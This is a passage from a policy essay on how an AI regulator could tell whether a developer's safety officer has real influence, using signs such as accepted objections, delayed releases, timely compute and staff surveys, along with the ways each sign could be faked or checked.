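| Sign | What is public in December 2026 | Easiest way to fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Objections that changed a decision | Nothing systematic, only what departing staff choose to tell | Encourage trivial objections and accept them |
| Delayed releases and training runs | Delays that the company chose to announce | Set an early date in private, then miss it |
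| Computing power the safety officer received | Some promises, but not what the company delivered | Supply it after the decision |
| Staff survey results | No developer appears to publish them, and resignations are a crude substitute | Ask the wrong people, or let managers see the answers |

Suppose a developer reports that managers accepted 45 of the 60 objections its safety officer raised last year. An inspector who reads the file might find that 41 of the 45 led to clearer wording in a model card or one more run of a test, while only four changed a safeguard, a release date or who could use the model. She should read the 15 rejected objections with particular care, because the serious ones may be among them. If managers accepted every objection, the inspector should ask why, since the officer may have learned to raise only those likely to succeed.

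A low number of objections is ambiguous too. RAND's *States with Low Workplace Nonfatal Injury Rates Have High Fatality Rates* (2012) reports the pattern in its title among American states. Deaths are hard to hide, so Mendeloff concluded that states reporting few injuries and many deaths were probably missing some of the injuries. He compared this with hospitals, where more reports of medical errors often mean more honest staff and more chances to learn. If an authority praised developers for having few objections, it would soon see fewer of them, but the models would be no safer.

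To assess a delay, the authority needs to know the original date, which outsiders never saw when Anthropic postponed a training run. A licence could require developers to file planned dates for large training runs and releases when they first set them, and to amend the filing when plans change. The authority could then ask what the company did with the extra time. If a model has the same safeguards after a six-week delay as before it, the delay probably happened for reasons other than safety.

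Access to computing power is the easiest sign to measure, but the timing matters more than the total. If the officer asks on Monday for 10,000 chip-hours to test a model due for release on Friday, and the company provides them the following week, its annual report could truthfully claim that it met her request in full. The log should therefore show how much computing power arrived before the release decision, and how long she waited compared with the product teams. The company's scheduling software already records most of this, so managers would have to tamper with it to change the figures.

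Survey questions should be about events, because "Does the company take safety seriously?" is easier to answer out of loyalty than "In the past six months, did you keep a safety concern to yourself?" An outside firm should hold the answers, because Boeing's employees doubted that their reporting portal was anonymous and many AI safety teams are small enough for a manager to guess who wrote what. Scores from small teams also fluctuate more. On a team of 40, two people changing their answers moves the score by five percentage points, so an authority should look at several rounds and read the comments.

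All four signs show whether the safety structure has influence, but not whether it is right. A developer whose officer wins every argument about a badly designed test still has means-ends decoupling. The closest AI equivalent to a death count is probably the number of serious flaws that outsiders find after release. Suppose two developers each make 12 releases a year. One records 60 internal objections, and outsiders later find three serious flaws. The other records five objections, and outsiders find nine. The second developer's low number of objections is much less reassuring given that outsiders found three times as many serious flaws in its releases.

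This figure depends on how many outsiders are looking, and a popular model will attract more of them. Developers could also lower it by threatening researchers with lawsuits, or by paying them for each flaw on condition that they keep quiet. A licence could forbid both and require developers to send every serious outside report, including those they paid for, to the authority within a few days.
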